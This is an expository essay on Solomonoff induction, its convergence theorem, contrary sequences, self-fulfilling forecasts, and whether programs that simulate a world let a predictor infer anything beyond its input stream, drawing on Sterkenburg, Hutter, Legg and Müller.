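# Solomonoff induction as a model of an input stream, and what is needed to model an agent's effect on the world

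## Sequences, programs and agents: the ideas needed

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it. In principle, it uses every computer program that could have printed the sequence so far, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and assigns each possible next symbol a probability proportional to the total weight of the programs that print it next. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1960. It belongs to algorithmic information theory, the study of how short a description of an object can be. Philosophers discuss it as a proposed answer to the problem of induction, which asks what, if anything, justifies conclusions about unobserved cases.

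Solomonoff induction forecasts observations, but a forecast can fail to tell an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions and receives observations in return, what its actions would do. Suppose an observer notes every evening whether a lamp across the room is lit. It always is, because a housekeeper presses the switch at dusk. The record supports a confident forecast that the lamp will be lit tomorrow evening. It doesn't show whether the lamp would light if the observer pressed the switch, since the observer has never pressed anything. If each press reverses the lamp, a press just after the housekeeper's would turn it off. Theorists have proposed several mathematical objects for predicting the effects of an agent's actions, and nearly all of them use the same ideas about strings, programs and probabilities.

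### Where the idea came from

Solomonoff (1926–2009) studied physics at the University of Chicago and discussed induction there with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap wanted a rule for computing how strongly given data support a prediction, an ambition that *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) traces back to Leibniz. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) describes an exchange at the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting, which gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, an organiser, thought every mathematical problem came down to finding an input from which a machine computes a desired output. Solomonoff raised the problem of predicting how a sequence continues from its start, which did not seem to fit. McCarthy wondered whether, if a machine had printed the start, whatever it printed next would be a reasonable continuation. In Solomonoff's 1960 report, as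 he summarised it in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, the probability of a sequence comes from the inputs that make a universal machine print it, and the shortest such input gives a first approximation. In the first half of a two-part paper, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) set out four models of induction and conceded that few of the results were rigorous. Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, gave the theory its present form around 1970. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Marcus Hutter (2000) combined it with decision theory to extend it to agents that act. The resulting agent is now called AIXI.

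### Strings and the programs that print them

A string is a finite row of symbols from a fixed alphabet, such as 0110. A sequence may go on for ever. Two symbols are enough, because groups of them can stand for the symbols of any larger finite alphabet. In the lamp record, 1 can mean lit and 0 dark. The stream is the sequence of symbols that a predictor receives, one at a time.

A Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of mechanical calculation, is a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite table of rules. A universal machine takes a description of any other Turing machine, together with that machine's input, and reproduces its behaviour. Ordinary computers do the same within the limits of their memory. The theory of prediction uses a universal machine that reads its program bit by bit in one direction, writes its output symbol by symbol, and never changes a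 symbol it has written. The length of a program is the number of bits the machine reads.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million symbols of alternating 0 and 1 can be printed by a short program, a loop with a counter. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. This length depends on the choice of universal machine, but only up to a constant, because one universal machine can run another's programs after reading a fixed translation prefix. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the constant is fixed once the two machines are chosen, but that for any one string, a suitable choice of machines can make the difference as large as one likes.

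Now let coin tosses supply the bits of the program. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the chance. The universal distribution M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^−length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum counts each program only up to the bit at which it has output x, so padding a program with more bits adds nothing to the sum. After x, the predicted probability that y comes next is M(xy)/M(x).

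The real sum has infinitely many terms, but suppose for illustration that exactly four programs print 0101, one of 5 bits and three of 7 bits. Their weights are 4/128, 1/128, 1/128 and 1/128, so M(0101) = 7/128. The 5-bit program and one 7-bit program go on to print 0, another 7-bit program goes on to print 1, and the last prints nothing more. The forecast is therefore 5/7 for a 0 and 1/7 for a 1, and the remaining 1/7 is the share of the program that prints nothing more. The complexity of 0101 here is 5 bits, while −log₂ M(0101) is about 4.2. Gács and Vitányi state that, in general, −log₂ M(x) never exceeds the length of the shortest program and is smaller by at most a logarithmic amount. Forecasting from the shortest program alone is thus often a fair approximation, although M includes every program in the sum.

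### Weighing hypotheses

M is also an instance of Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given data. The rule starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior, which is the weight each hypothesis has before any data arrive. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it assigns to the data. To get the posterior, we multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and rescale the results so that they sum to 1.

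Three hypotheses about the lamp are that it is always lit (prior 1/2), that a fair coin toss decides each evening whether it is lit (1/4), and that it alternates, starting lit (1/4). On the first evening the lamp is lit. The likelihoods are 1, 1/2 and 1. Multiplying them by the priors gives 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4, which normalise to posteriors of 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. The hypotheses give a lit lamp on the second evening probabilities of 1, 1/2 and 0. The average of these, weighted by the posteriors, is 9/14, or about 64 per cent. If the lamp is lit again, alternation is ruled out and the posterior for "always lit" rises to 8/9.

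A mixture is the weighted average of the hypotheses, treated as a single distribution. Here the mixture gives "lit" probability 7/8 and "lit, lit" probability 9/16, and dividing 9/16 by 7/8 gives the same 9/14. With the mixture, one can therefore forecast by division without tracking the posteriors.

Bayes' rule does not supply the prior, and Solomonoff was looking for one that would work for any problem. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, calls Kolmogorov complexity a side product of that search. The sum over programs that defines M is, up to a constant factor, a mixture over an enormous list of hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write this mixture as Σ wᵢνᵢ(x), where νᵢ is the i-th hypothesis on the list and wᵢ is its prior weight, for instance 1/(i(i+1)). One can therefore speak of either programs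 or hypotheses.

### Semimeasures, approximation from below, and dominance

The hypotheses on that list are semimeasures, which give each string a number at least as large as the sum of the numbers they give to its one-symbol extensions. In an ordinary probability measure, the two are equal. The toy machine gives one string 7/128 but its extensions only 5/128 and 1/128, and the missing 1/128 belongs to the program that stopped printing.

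*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a still simpler example. The empty string gets 1, and every nonempty string of n symbols gets 2^−(n+1). The strings 0 and 1 therefore get a quarter each, so half the probability is lost at the first step and none afterwards. Some theorists interpret lost probability as the chance that the sequence ends, which for an agent would be a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match such a chance, and they find it equally natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures mainly as a formal necessity. The theory cannot leave out the programs that stall, because no algorithm can pick out the programs that define proper probability measures.

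The hypotheses are also lower semicomputable, meaning a program can approximate their values from below. For M(x), the procedure is to run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add 2^−length to a running total whenever one of them prints x. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x). In general, no one can tell how far the total still is below M(x), because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x.

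One distribution dominates another if it gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. The fair coin does not dominate "always lit", because it gives a run of n lit evenings probability 2^−n, which falls below any fixed fraction of 1 as n grows. The three-way mixture dominates "always lit" with fraction 1/2, because it puts half its weight on that hypothesis. Levin proved that M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure. The fraction can be tiny, perhaps 2^−100 for a hypothesis that needs a 100-bit program, but it does not shrink as the data grow. The theorem that M's forecasts converge on the true probabilities of a computable source depends on this property.

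### Actions, percepts and histories

Now let the observer use the switch. At each step t the agent sends out an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ. The alternating record a₁e₁a₂e₂… is the history. Suppose the lamp starts dark, each press reverses it, nobody else touches the switch, and the agent can either press or wait. Four steps might run:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | press | wait | press | wait |
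| Percept | lit | lit | dark | dark |

The history, in order, is press, lit, wait, lit, press, dark, wait, dark. A predictor that receives only the percepts gets the stream 1100.

A policy is the rule that turns the history so far into the next action, such as "press on odd-numbered steps". An environment is the rule that turns the history and the latest action into the next percept. Either rule may involve chance. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and environment as two Turing machines, each writing on a tape that the other reads. In each cycle, the agent writes an action, the environment reads it and writes a percept, and the agent reads the percept. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot access. Hutter divides the percept into an observation and a reward, a number whose total the agent tries to maximise, but the lamp example requires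 only the observation.

For an environment ν, the expression ν(e‖a) is the probability of the percepts e when the agent takes the actions a. It is a product of one-step predictions. If a press works nine times in ten and waiting changes nothing, the percepts above have probability 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 under the actions above. Under four waits their probability is 0, since the lamp would have stayed dark. The double bar means that a percept may depend on actions up to its own step but not on later ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) writes policies in the same form, π(a‖e), with each action depending only on earlier percepts and actions.

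Multiplying the policy's probabilities by the environment's gives the probability of a whole history. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to press the switch would take these four actions with probability 1/16, so the full history has probability 0.81/16, about 0.05. Unlike 0.81, which describes only the lamp and its switch, this figure also depends on the agent's habits.

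### Notation

Four symbols stand for the main kinds of model:

| Symbol | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| M(x) | a string x from a stream | the probability that the stream begins with x |
| ξ(e‖a) | actions a, supplied from outside, and percepts e | the probability of e under a, averaged over environments |
| J(a,e) | a whole history | the probability of that history, actions included |
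| T(s,c) or T(s) | a state of the world, with or without the agents' choices c | the next state |

The environment mixture ξ(e‖a) = Σ w(ν)ν(e‖a) is a Bayesian mixture like the one for the lamp, with environments as its hypotheses. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines it for any countable class of environments, each with a positive prior weight; AIXI uses a universal class. In their paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter write ξ^AI for this mixture and ξ_U for a universal distribution over whole histories. Hutter's 2003 paper uses y for actions and x for percepts.

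The same embeddedness paper notes that ξ(e‖a) is not a semimeasure over histories. In the lamp example, the first-step probabilities of "lit" and "dark" sum to 1 if the agent presses and to 1 if it waits, so the four possible one-step histories would total 2. A joint model J shares a total of at most 1 among all four, so it must also assign a probability to pressing. Under J, an action can be evidence about which hypothesis is true (conditioning), whereas ξ treats the action as set from outside the model, so it is not evidence about the hypotheses (intervening).

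A transition function T describes how the world changes, whether or not anyone perceives it. If a light switch always works, T(dark, press) = lit. This transition function is open because the choice to press comes from outside the state. A closed transition function, T(s), takes only the state as input, so the state s must already contain whatever leads to the press, including the person at the switch.

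## What Solomonoff induction assumes about its data

If a computable source produces the stream, Solomonoff induction's forecasts provably approach the true probabilities, and their total error is finite. This result depends on several assumptions about the data, including that the forecasts do not affect what comes next.

### The forecast rule and an example

Besides the sum over programs, M has a second standard definition, as a mixture in which hypotheses with shorter descriptions get more weight:

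M(x) = the sum of 2^−K(ν) · ν(x) over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν.

Here K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that prints the position of ν on a fixed list of these semimeasures. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, explains that the weight does not depend on the position itself because a larger number can have a shorter description. For example, 2^1000 has a short description, but a far smaller number made of 100 random binary digits does not. Most results hold for both definitions, and under either one the predicted probability that symbol b follows the string x is M(xb)/M(x).

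Suppose the stream so far is 010101 and, for illustration, that there are only three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Program length | Prior weight | Probability of 010101 | Weight × probability | Forecast of 0 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | 5 bits | 128/4096 | 1 | 128/4096 | 1 |
| Alternate for six symbols, then print 1s | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 1 | 1/4096 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 3 bits | 512/4096 | 1/64 | 8/4096 | 1/2 |

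The products add up to 137/4096. Alternation contributes all of its 128/4096 to the forecast of a 0, and the coin contributes half of its 8/4096. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is therefore 132/137, or about 0.96.

The coin hypothesis started with about 80 per cent of the weight, but lost most of it because it spreads its probability evenly over all 64 strings of six symbols. The other two hypotheses fit the data equally well, so their weights differ only because their programs differ in length. If the seventh symbol were a 1, it would rule out alternation. The predicted probability of another 1 would then be 3/5, and three more 1s would raise it to 5/6.

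### The convergence theorem

Let μ be the true probability distribution of the stream. The theorem requires μ to be a computable probability measure, which means that some program can calculate μ(x) to any desired accuracy and that no probability goes missing. At each step t, take the difference between the probabilities that M and μ give to a 0, square it, and average the result over the strings that μ might have produced so far. Call this expected squared error Sₜ. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that, for binary streams,

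S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ).

The factor ln 2 / 2 is about 0.35. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the errors over an infinite stream add up to less than 35. The expected squared error can therefore reach 0.01, which corresponds to a typical miss of 0.1, at fewer than 3,500 steps. The theorem does not tell us which steps these are. (This is the bound for the mixture. For the sum over programs, one has to add a constant.)

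The first step of the proof is an inequality. Up to any step n, the sum of the errors is at most half the average, under μ, of ln(μ(x)/M(x)) over strings x of length n. This holds for any semimeasure in place of M. The second step uses dominance. The mixture contains μ with weight 2^−K(μ), so M(x) is at least 2^−K(μ) · μ(x), and ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is at most K(μ) · ln 2. The sum of the errors is therefore at most (K(μ) · ln 2)/2. This bound does not depend on n, so it holds however long the stream runs.

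The role of dominance is easiest to see when the source deterministically prints one sequence. M(x) is then the product of the probabilities M assigned to each symbol that appeared. Dominance keeps this product from falling below 2^−K(μ). Each time M assigns the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, the product at least halves, so this can happen at most K(μ) times. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the probability M assigns to the correct symbol is within 1/t of 1 at all but a vanishing fraction of steps t. For random sources, the same work gives convergence with probability 1, both for the next symbol and for forecasts arbitrarily far ahead.

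Solomonoff's theorem does not require observations to be independent of each other, or the process behind them to stay the same over time, as many statistical methods do. It applies to repeated throws of a die, which are independent. It also applies to one of Legg's examples, in which a pebble moves around a ring of 20 cells by throws of a die, so its next position depends on its present one. The next symbol can even depend on the entire past. A coin's bias can drift from 0.1 to 0.9 over a million tosses, provided a program can compute the drift. More complicated sources are also covered, but they have a larger K(μ), which permits more error before the forecasts settle.

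### The stream and its source

The data must form a single stream. In the setting that Sterkenburg uses, each trial reveals one of two symbols, and the forecast may depend only on the symbols revealed so far. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends the convergence result to any finite alphabet. Someone still has to decide beforehand what each symbol stands for and how to merge readings from several instruments into one sequence. For example, an observer with a lamp and a thermometer might record the lamp's state and then the temperature every evening.

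This restriction is weaker than it looks. If a technician swaps the two instruments on the thousandth evening, the combined record still has a computable source, with a somewhat longer description. Sterkenburg suggests that the setting may even have a claim to be universal, to the extent that we can translate other learning problems into it. But the theorem applies only to the symbols in the stream. It doesn't cover anything that leaves no trace there, such as the housekeeper who presses the lamp's switch.

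The next assumption is that the source is computable, meaning that a program can calculate the probabilities of its outcomes. A fair coin qualifies because each toss has probability 1/2 of landing heads, even though almost no infinite sequence of tosses has a program that prints it. A coin would not qualify if the binary digits of its bias encoded which computer programs eventually halt, because no algorithm can compute those digits.

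It is hard to know whether every process in nature is computable. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Schervish's remark that nature is not subject to the same computability restrictions as statisticians. One response is to compare M with other predictors and assume nothing about the source. Suppose a forecast's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred, so that a forecast of 1/2 has a loss of one bit and a forecast of 1/4 has a loss of two. On every finite string, a mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in the mixture by at most −log₂ of that predictor's weight. A predictor with weight 2^−100 can therefore never get more than 100 bits ahead of the mixture. For the coin with the incomputable bias, a simple rule that estimates the bias from past frequencies does well, and M does nearly as well.

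The theorem also assumes that the stream never ends, since under a probability measure the probabilities of the possible next symbols always add up to 1. M loses some probability to programs that stop printing, but on an endless stream from a deterministic computable source, this loss shrinks toward zero. Summed over all steps, the probability that M gives to wrong symbols and to stopping is at most K(μ) · ln 2, or about 69 for a 100-bit source. If the stream does end, no symbol marks the ending, so nothing confirms or refutes the last forecast. Sterkenburg questions reading the lost probability as the chance of an ending, asking why one would not encode the ending in the stream instead. Solomonoff proposed rescaling the forecasts so that they add up to 1, but then no program can approximate the resulting distribution from below.

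### No influence on the data

Legg describes Solomonoff's setting as passive, meaning that predictions, right or wrong, don't affect the rest of the sequence. His examples are the movements of the planets and, for an observer with too little money to move prices, the stock market. He formally defines an environment as passive if the probabilities of the next observation depend only on earlier observations, and not on the agent's actions. A passive environment may still reward good guesses. In one example, the observations are the successive digits of π, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for naming the next digit correctly. A wrong guess reduces that reward in proportion to the size of the error, but it doesn't affect later rewards, because the digits of π stay the same.

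This assumption enters the proof of the convergence theorem through the requirement that μ be a computable function of the stream, and is not stated separately. Suppose a newspaper publishes forecasts from an ordinary computer program, and the public reacts to them in some computable way. The program and the public together form a computable source, which M would learn to predict if nobody saw M's forecasts. But if the public reacts to M's own forecasts, the true probabilities depend on numbers that no program can compute. In general, μ is then not a computable measure, so there is no finite K(μ) to put into the proof's bound.

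### The contrary sequence

A source that reacts to forecasts can defeat any computable predictor. If the predictor names either 0 or 1 at each step, the source can run the predictor and print the other symbol. This produces the predictor's contrary sequence. For instance, a predictor might name whichever symbol has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. It starts by naming 0, so the first symbol is 1. It then names 1, so the second symbol is 0. That makes a tie, and the cycle starts again. The contrary sequence is 101010…, a trivial pattern on which the predictor is wrong every time. Legg proves that a contrary sequence is never much more complex than the predictor, since a program can print it by running the predictor and flipping each answer.

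Probabilistic forecasts do not solve the problem, because the source can always print a symbol whose forecast probability is at most 1/2. The mixture of three hypotheses above initially assigns 0 a probability of about 0.60. The contrary source prints a 1, which eliminates both alternating hypotheses and leaves only the fair coin. The forecast then stays at 1/2, even if the source breaks ties by printing 0 and so produces the stream 1000000….

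Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Carnap's inductive logic. As Sterkenburg reconstructs it, Putnam required a universal method of prediction to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern. No method can meet both conditions, because the contrary sequence of a computable method is a computable pattern that the method never detects. Legg gives a quantitative version, in which a predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must have a complexity of roughly n or more, so a simple computable predictor always fails on some simple sequence.

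In the philosophy of physics, *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* discusses a related case, in which a physical device calculates predictions from complete information about the past. If such a device is possible, the laws of physics should also allow it to be connected to a second device that does the opposite of whatever the first predicts. The two devices can exist together, but the first cannot deliver a correct prediction of the second's behaviour in time for the second to act on it.

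M meets Putnam's first condition but fails the second, which also limits the sources M can learn. Suppose a source had access to M's forecasts and always printed the symbol to which M assigned the lower probability. M(x) would then at least halve with every symbol. But if a program generated this sequence, dominance would keep M(x) above some fixed positive number. So no program generates the sequence, and no hypothesis in M's class predicts it with certainty.

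As an assignment of probabilities to strings, M belongs to its own hypothesis class, because it is a lower semicomputable semimeasure. Sterkenburg presents this as the reason for using semimeasures. The common claim that M lies outside its class is true if the class is restricted to computable measures, which are the sources that the convergence theorem covers. M's forecasts, the ratios M(xb)/M(x), are also harder to compute than M itself. A program can approximate the numerator and the denominator from below, but the ratio may go up or down as both estimates rise.

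Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate these forecasts from below. If one could, a second program could use it to print 1s until the forecast of another 1 rose above 1/2, then print a single 0 and start again. The wait would always end, because M's forecast of another 1 approaches 1 on any sequence that settles into 1s. The printed sequence would be computable, yet M would give the wrong symbol a probability above 1/2 infinitely often, which the convergence theorem rules out. A program can at best produce a series of estimates that converges on the forecast, with no assurance that each estimate is better than the last.

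M's hypotheses therefore leave out some worlds that contain a Solomonoff predictor and react to it. One attempt to build a hypothesis class that includes these worlds uses reflective oracles, which answer questions about machines that may consult the same oracle.

### Choice of machine and incomputability

Critics often raise two other objections to Solomonoff induction. The first is that the forecasts depend on the choice of universal machine. Suppose another machine swaps the lengths of the two alternating hypotheses, so that "alternate" takes 12 bits and "alternate for six symbols, then print 1s" takes 5. After 010101, the probability of a 0 falls from 132/137 to 5/137. The standard reply is that the difference disappears with more data, because each machine's version of M converges on the true probabilities of any computable source. This is correct, but six symbols are too few for the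 difference to disappear. Sterkenburg also points out that for any two versions of M, there are individual sequences on which their forecasts never converge, though a computable source produces such sequences with probability zero.

The second objection is that nobody can run an incomputable method. Defenders reply that it can serve as an ideal that real methods approximate by limiting the number of computation steps. Sterkenburg is sceptical because, with any fixed limit, the approximation is an ordinary computable predictor, so it has a contrary sequence and loses the guarantee that made M attractive. Two such approximations also need not converge on the same forecasts, even when the source is computable. A defender who answers the second objection with approximations therefore can no longer answer the first by appealing to convergence. The second objection counts against M as practical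 advice but does not affect the theorem.

### Self-fulfilling forecasts

When a stream depends on the forecasts made about it, a forecast can fail or come true because somebody made it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the study of such effects to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are impossible because a forecast with enough authority changes the economy. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still be accurate. Let R(q) be the true probability of an event after someone publishes the forecast q. The forecast is accurate if R(q) = q, meaning that q is a fixed point of R.

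If R is continuous, it has at least one fixed point. R(0) cannot be below 0 and R(1) cannot be above 1, so the graph of R must meet the diagonal somewhere. The contrary source's R is not continuous. It jumps from 1 to 0 at q = 1/2 without meeting the diagonal, so it has no fixed point.

An election can serve as a small example. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models a race in which a very confident forecast makes the result less certain, for instance because supporters of the apparent winner stay at home. If p is the candidate's chance of winning without any forecast, then

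R(q) = s · 1/2 + (1 − s) · p, where s = 4(q − 1/2)².

Let p, the candidate's chance if the newspaper publishes nothing, be 5/6. If the newspaper publishes 5/6, the chance drops to 37/54, or about 0.69. If it publishes 3/4, then s is 1/4 and the chance is 1/8 + 5/8 = 3/4, so the accurate public forecast is 3/4.

A forecaster can arrive at 3/4 without knowing that the forecasts affect the results. Suppose many similar elections are held in each round, and the newspaper publishes the previous round's winning frequency as its forecast. The forecasts would be about 0.83, 0.69, 0.79, 0.72 and 0.77, and would keep getting closer to 0.75. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe general conditions under which this kind of repeated updating converges. The main one is that the forecasts' influence is not too strong.

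A fixed point can also be far from what would have happened without a forecast. In *Predicting perverse donors*, a donor pays one pound more than the predicted amount, up to a maximum of £2,000,000. The only accurate prediction is £2,000,000, even if the donor had originally planned to give very little.

When a forecast affects the outcome, an inaccurate forecast can have a smaller expected error than an accurate one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that, under mild conditions, the forecast with the best score is almost never a fixed point. In the election example, the accurate forecast of 0.75 has an expected squared error of 0.1875. If the newspaper publishes 0.70 instead, the candidate's chance rises to 0.78, and the expected squared error falls to about 0.178. A forecaster who only wanted a good score would publish the inaccurate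 figure, because it makes the election easier to predict. Solomonoff's formula makes no such adjustment, because it computes M(xb)/M(x) from past symbols without accounting for what the forecast will cause.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that accuracy of this kind is easy to achieve but may be of little use. Perdomo proves that a forecaster who may randomise can find forecasts that agree with the outcomes on a set of statistical tests chosen in advance, however the outcomes depend on the forecasts, even if R is not continuous. But such forecasts can pass every test and still explain none of the variation in the outcomes. For example, if a housekeeper lights the lamp each evening with the probability that the observer has forecast, then R(q) = q and every forecast is a fixed point. An observer who always forecasts 1/2 will find the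 lamp lit on about half of the evenings, with an expected squared error of 1/4 each time. Always forecasting 1 would be equally accurate in this sense and have no error.

This also weakens the usual reply about the choice of machine. Suppose the housekeeper lights the lamp whenever the forecast probability of "lit" is above 1/2 and leaves it dark otherwise. One predictor gives "always lit" a prior of 3/5 and "always dark" a prior of 2/5, and a second predictor has these reversed. The lamp is lit every evening with the first predictor and stays dark every evening with the second. More data never removes the disagreement between the predictors, because their priors determine which data arrive. After one evening, each predictor assigns probability 1 to its own hypothesis, and all its later forecasts are correct. Neither record includes an evening when the forecast favoured the other outcome,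 so neither contains evidence that the forecast affected the lamp.

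## From a program that prints the stream to a world that contains the observer

A hypothesis in M only has to print the stream or assign probabilities to it, so it need not represent a lamp, a switch or a housekeeper. Some programs simulate a whole world and print what one observer in it would receive, while others produce the symbols directly. M weights both kinds only by their length and output, so it is unclear what M implies, if anything, about things that never appear in the stream.

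### Laws, initial state and location rule

John Conway's Game of Life is a world with very short laws. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all change together in steps. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The initial state is the set of cells that are alive at the start. If these are just three adjacent cells in a row, they become a column at the next step, then a row again, and so on for ever.

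A program can simulate this world without printing anything. To print a stream, it also needs a location rule, which specifies where in the world's states to read the percepts. If the rule is to print 1 whenever the cell at the left end of the original row is alive, and 0 otherwise, the stream is 101010…. In the same world, reading the cell above the centre gives 010101…, reading the centre gives 111111…, and reading a distant cell gives 000000….

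*Law without law* (Müller, 2017) formally defines such a program. A computable process produces a sequence of world states, each depending only on the one before and possibly on chance. A computable function reads the observer's record from each state as a string of bits, which either stays the same or grows by one bit from one state to the next. The process supplies the laws and the initial state, and the function is the location rule. Since the function reads the entire record each time, the world must contain a lasting memory of everything observed, such as the hard disk behind a camera.

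For the stream 101010…, simulating a world is wasteful. The program "alternate" took only 5 bits in the earlier example. A simulated world pays off when the stream is long and varied. Suppose a camera in an enormous Game of Life world records one bit per step, and that the parts of the program have these lengths, chosen for illustration:

| Part of the program | What it specifies | Bits |
|---|---|---|
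| Laws | how cells change | 60 |
| Initial state | which cells start alive | 40 |
| Location rule | the camera's row, column and first step (100 bits each), and how to turn its cells into percepts (100 bits) | 400 |

A row number takes 100 bits if there are 2^100 (about 10^30) rows. The history of the entire world therefore takes 100 bits to describe, but the view from one camera takes 500. Müller cites a similar argument by the physicist Max Tegmark that the laws and early state of the real universe may have a short description even though any one observer's data are complex.

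The simplest competitor is a program consisting of an instruction to print the bits that follow, then the percepts themselves. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the program is 220 bits long after 200 percepts and has 2^280 times the weight of the 500-bit world program. It gives 0 and 1 each a probability of 1/2 of being the next symbol, because the next bit in its list could be either. After 480 percepts, both programs are 500 bits long. If only these two programs matter, the symbol the world program predicts next has a probability of 3/4, the average of 1/2 and 1. Ten percepts later, the world program has 1,024 times the weight of its competitor, and the probability is above 0.999.

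In practice many other programs compete, including some that reproduce regularities in the camera's view without simulating a world. The world program dominates only if all of these are clearly longer than 500 bits. Müller (2024) points out in *Algorithmic idealism* that the world and the observer's place in it must both be simple to specify. A world with laws 300 bits longer would have the same weight if the camera's address in it were 300 bits shorter. Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents within physical worlds, it counts as a defect that the rule for locating the observer adds to the program's length.

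### Worlds that no data can separate

A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Suppose we add a glider to the world with three live cells, far from those cells and moving away from them. With the same location rule, the program still prints 101010…. The percepts will always be the same in both worlds, even though only one contains a glider.

If describing the glider takes 20 more bits, the original program has 2^20 (about a million) times the weight. Both programs assign probability 1 to each symbol that appears, so Bayes' rule leaves this ratio unchanged even after a billion percepts. If we define M as a mixture over semimeasures, the two programs don't count as separate hypotheses, because they assign the same probability to every string.

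This makes the choice of universal machine a more serious problem than it was for forecasts, which converge if a computable source produces the stream. If the glider world has the shorter program on the chosen machine, the odds will always favour the glider.

The two worlds can also differ far more than this. A computer in another universe, with different laws, might be running the Game of Life, and a program could simulate that universe and print the same camera's record. If this program were the shortest, it would forecast perfectly, but the observer would be wrong to conclude that such a computer exists. Müller sees the same freedom in ordinary physics, where one can describe spacetime in different coordinates, or add guiding waves to quantum theory, without changing any prediction, and he regards the choice as a matter of usefulness.

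### The dispute over solipsism

Solipsism is the view that only one's own experience exists, or that nothing else can be known. On one reading, Solomonoff induction is solipsistic because M is only a distribution over strings. Anyone who concludes that the distant glider exists, or that the lamp is still in the room when nobody is looking, has added something to M.

Defenders reply that a hypothesis can contain a whole world even though only its output affects its weight. We can pause the simulation at noon and inspect its state to find out what the hypothesis implies about the lamp at that time. The simulated world can also continue after the stream ends. For example, a program might simulate a universe that lasts forever and a camera that breaks on Tuesday. The program prints nothing after Tuesday but continues the simulation. Defenders also expect that, in a computable universe, the laws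 plus an address will be close to the shortest description of a long and varied record. M ignores running time, so skipping the cells that never affect the camera would not in itself increase a program's weight, and the extra instructions to skip them would usually make the program longer.

The first reading is correct about M, and the reply is correct about many of the programs in the sum. But the reply requires someone to inspect the program and decide which of its internal states represent a lamp. The forecast formula doesn't include this step, and neither the program's length nor its past success settles the decision. For the record 101010…, the shortest program may have no internal state that represents anything outside the stream.

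### Müller's theory

Müller accepts the solipsistic starting point and tries to derive the appearance of an external world from it. He is motivated by cases where the usual method of prediction fails. *Algorithmic idealism* describes this method in three steps: find your location in the world, model how the world evolves, and read off the probabilities for what happens at your location. Suppose a machine copies a woman named Freya, and one copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. We can work out what each copy sees from a complete physical description, but Freya cannot use it to work out beforehand how likely she is to see blue, because two location rules continue her record equally well.

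In *Law without law*, the basic object is an observer state, a finite binary string that contains all of an observer's memory and current observations, conscious or not. From state x, the observer moves to x0 or x1. Müller takes the probabilities of these two moves from M and rescales them to add up to 1. Since M depends on the choice of universal machine, the theory predicts only what holds for every choice.

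Müller interprets these probabilities as objective chances, not as anyone's beliefs. For example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall, even if it cannot expect one.

The main result reverses Solomonoff's theorem, in which a computable source μ produces the stream. Müller assumes that M itself produces the stream, and proves that for any computable measure μ, the chances converge to those of μ with probability at least 2^−K(μ). The proof has two steps:

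1. By Solomonoff's theorem, there is a set of infinite streams that has probability 1 under μ and on which the forecasts of M and μ converge.
2. By dominance, this set of streams has a probability of at least 2^−K(μ) under M, and the rescaling can only increase this.

If μ is a fair coin and K(μ) is 3 bits, there is a probability of at least 1/8 that the chances approach those of a fair coin. For the camera in the Game of Life, with its 500-bit program, the bound is only 2^−500.

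When the chances do converge to a simple μ, a short program can generate them. Müller identifies that program's computation with the observer's external world. The computation starts in a simple state, as our universe seems to have done at the Big Bang, and follows laws that have a short description. But the observer's next state depends only on its current state, and the world is a model that helps to predict the next state. Müller calls such computations "extremely convenient (and hence meaningful) fictions".

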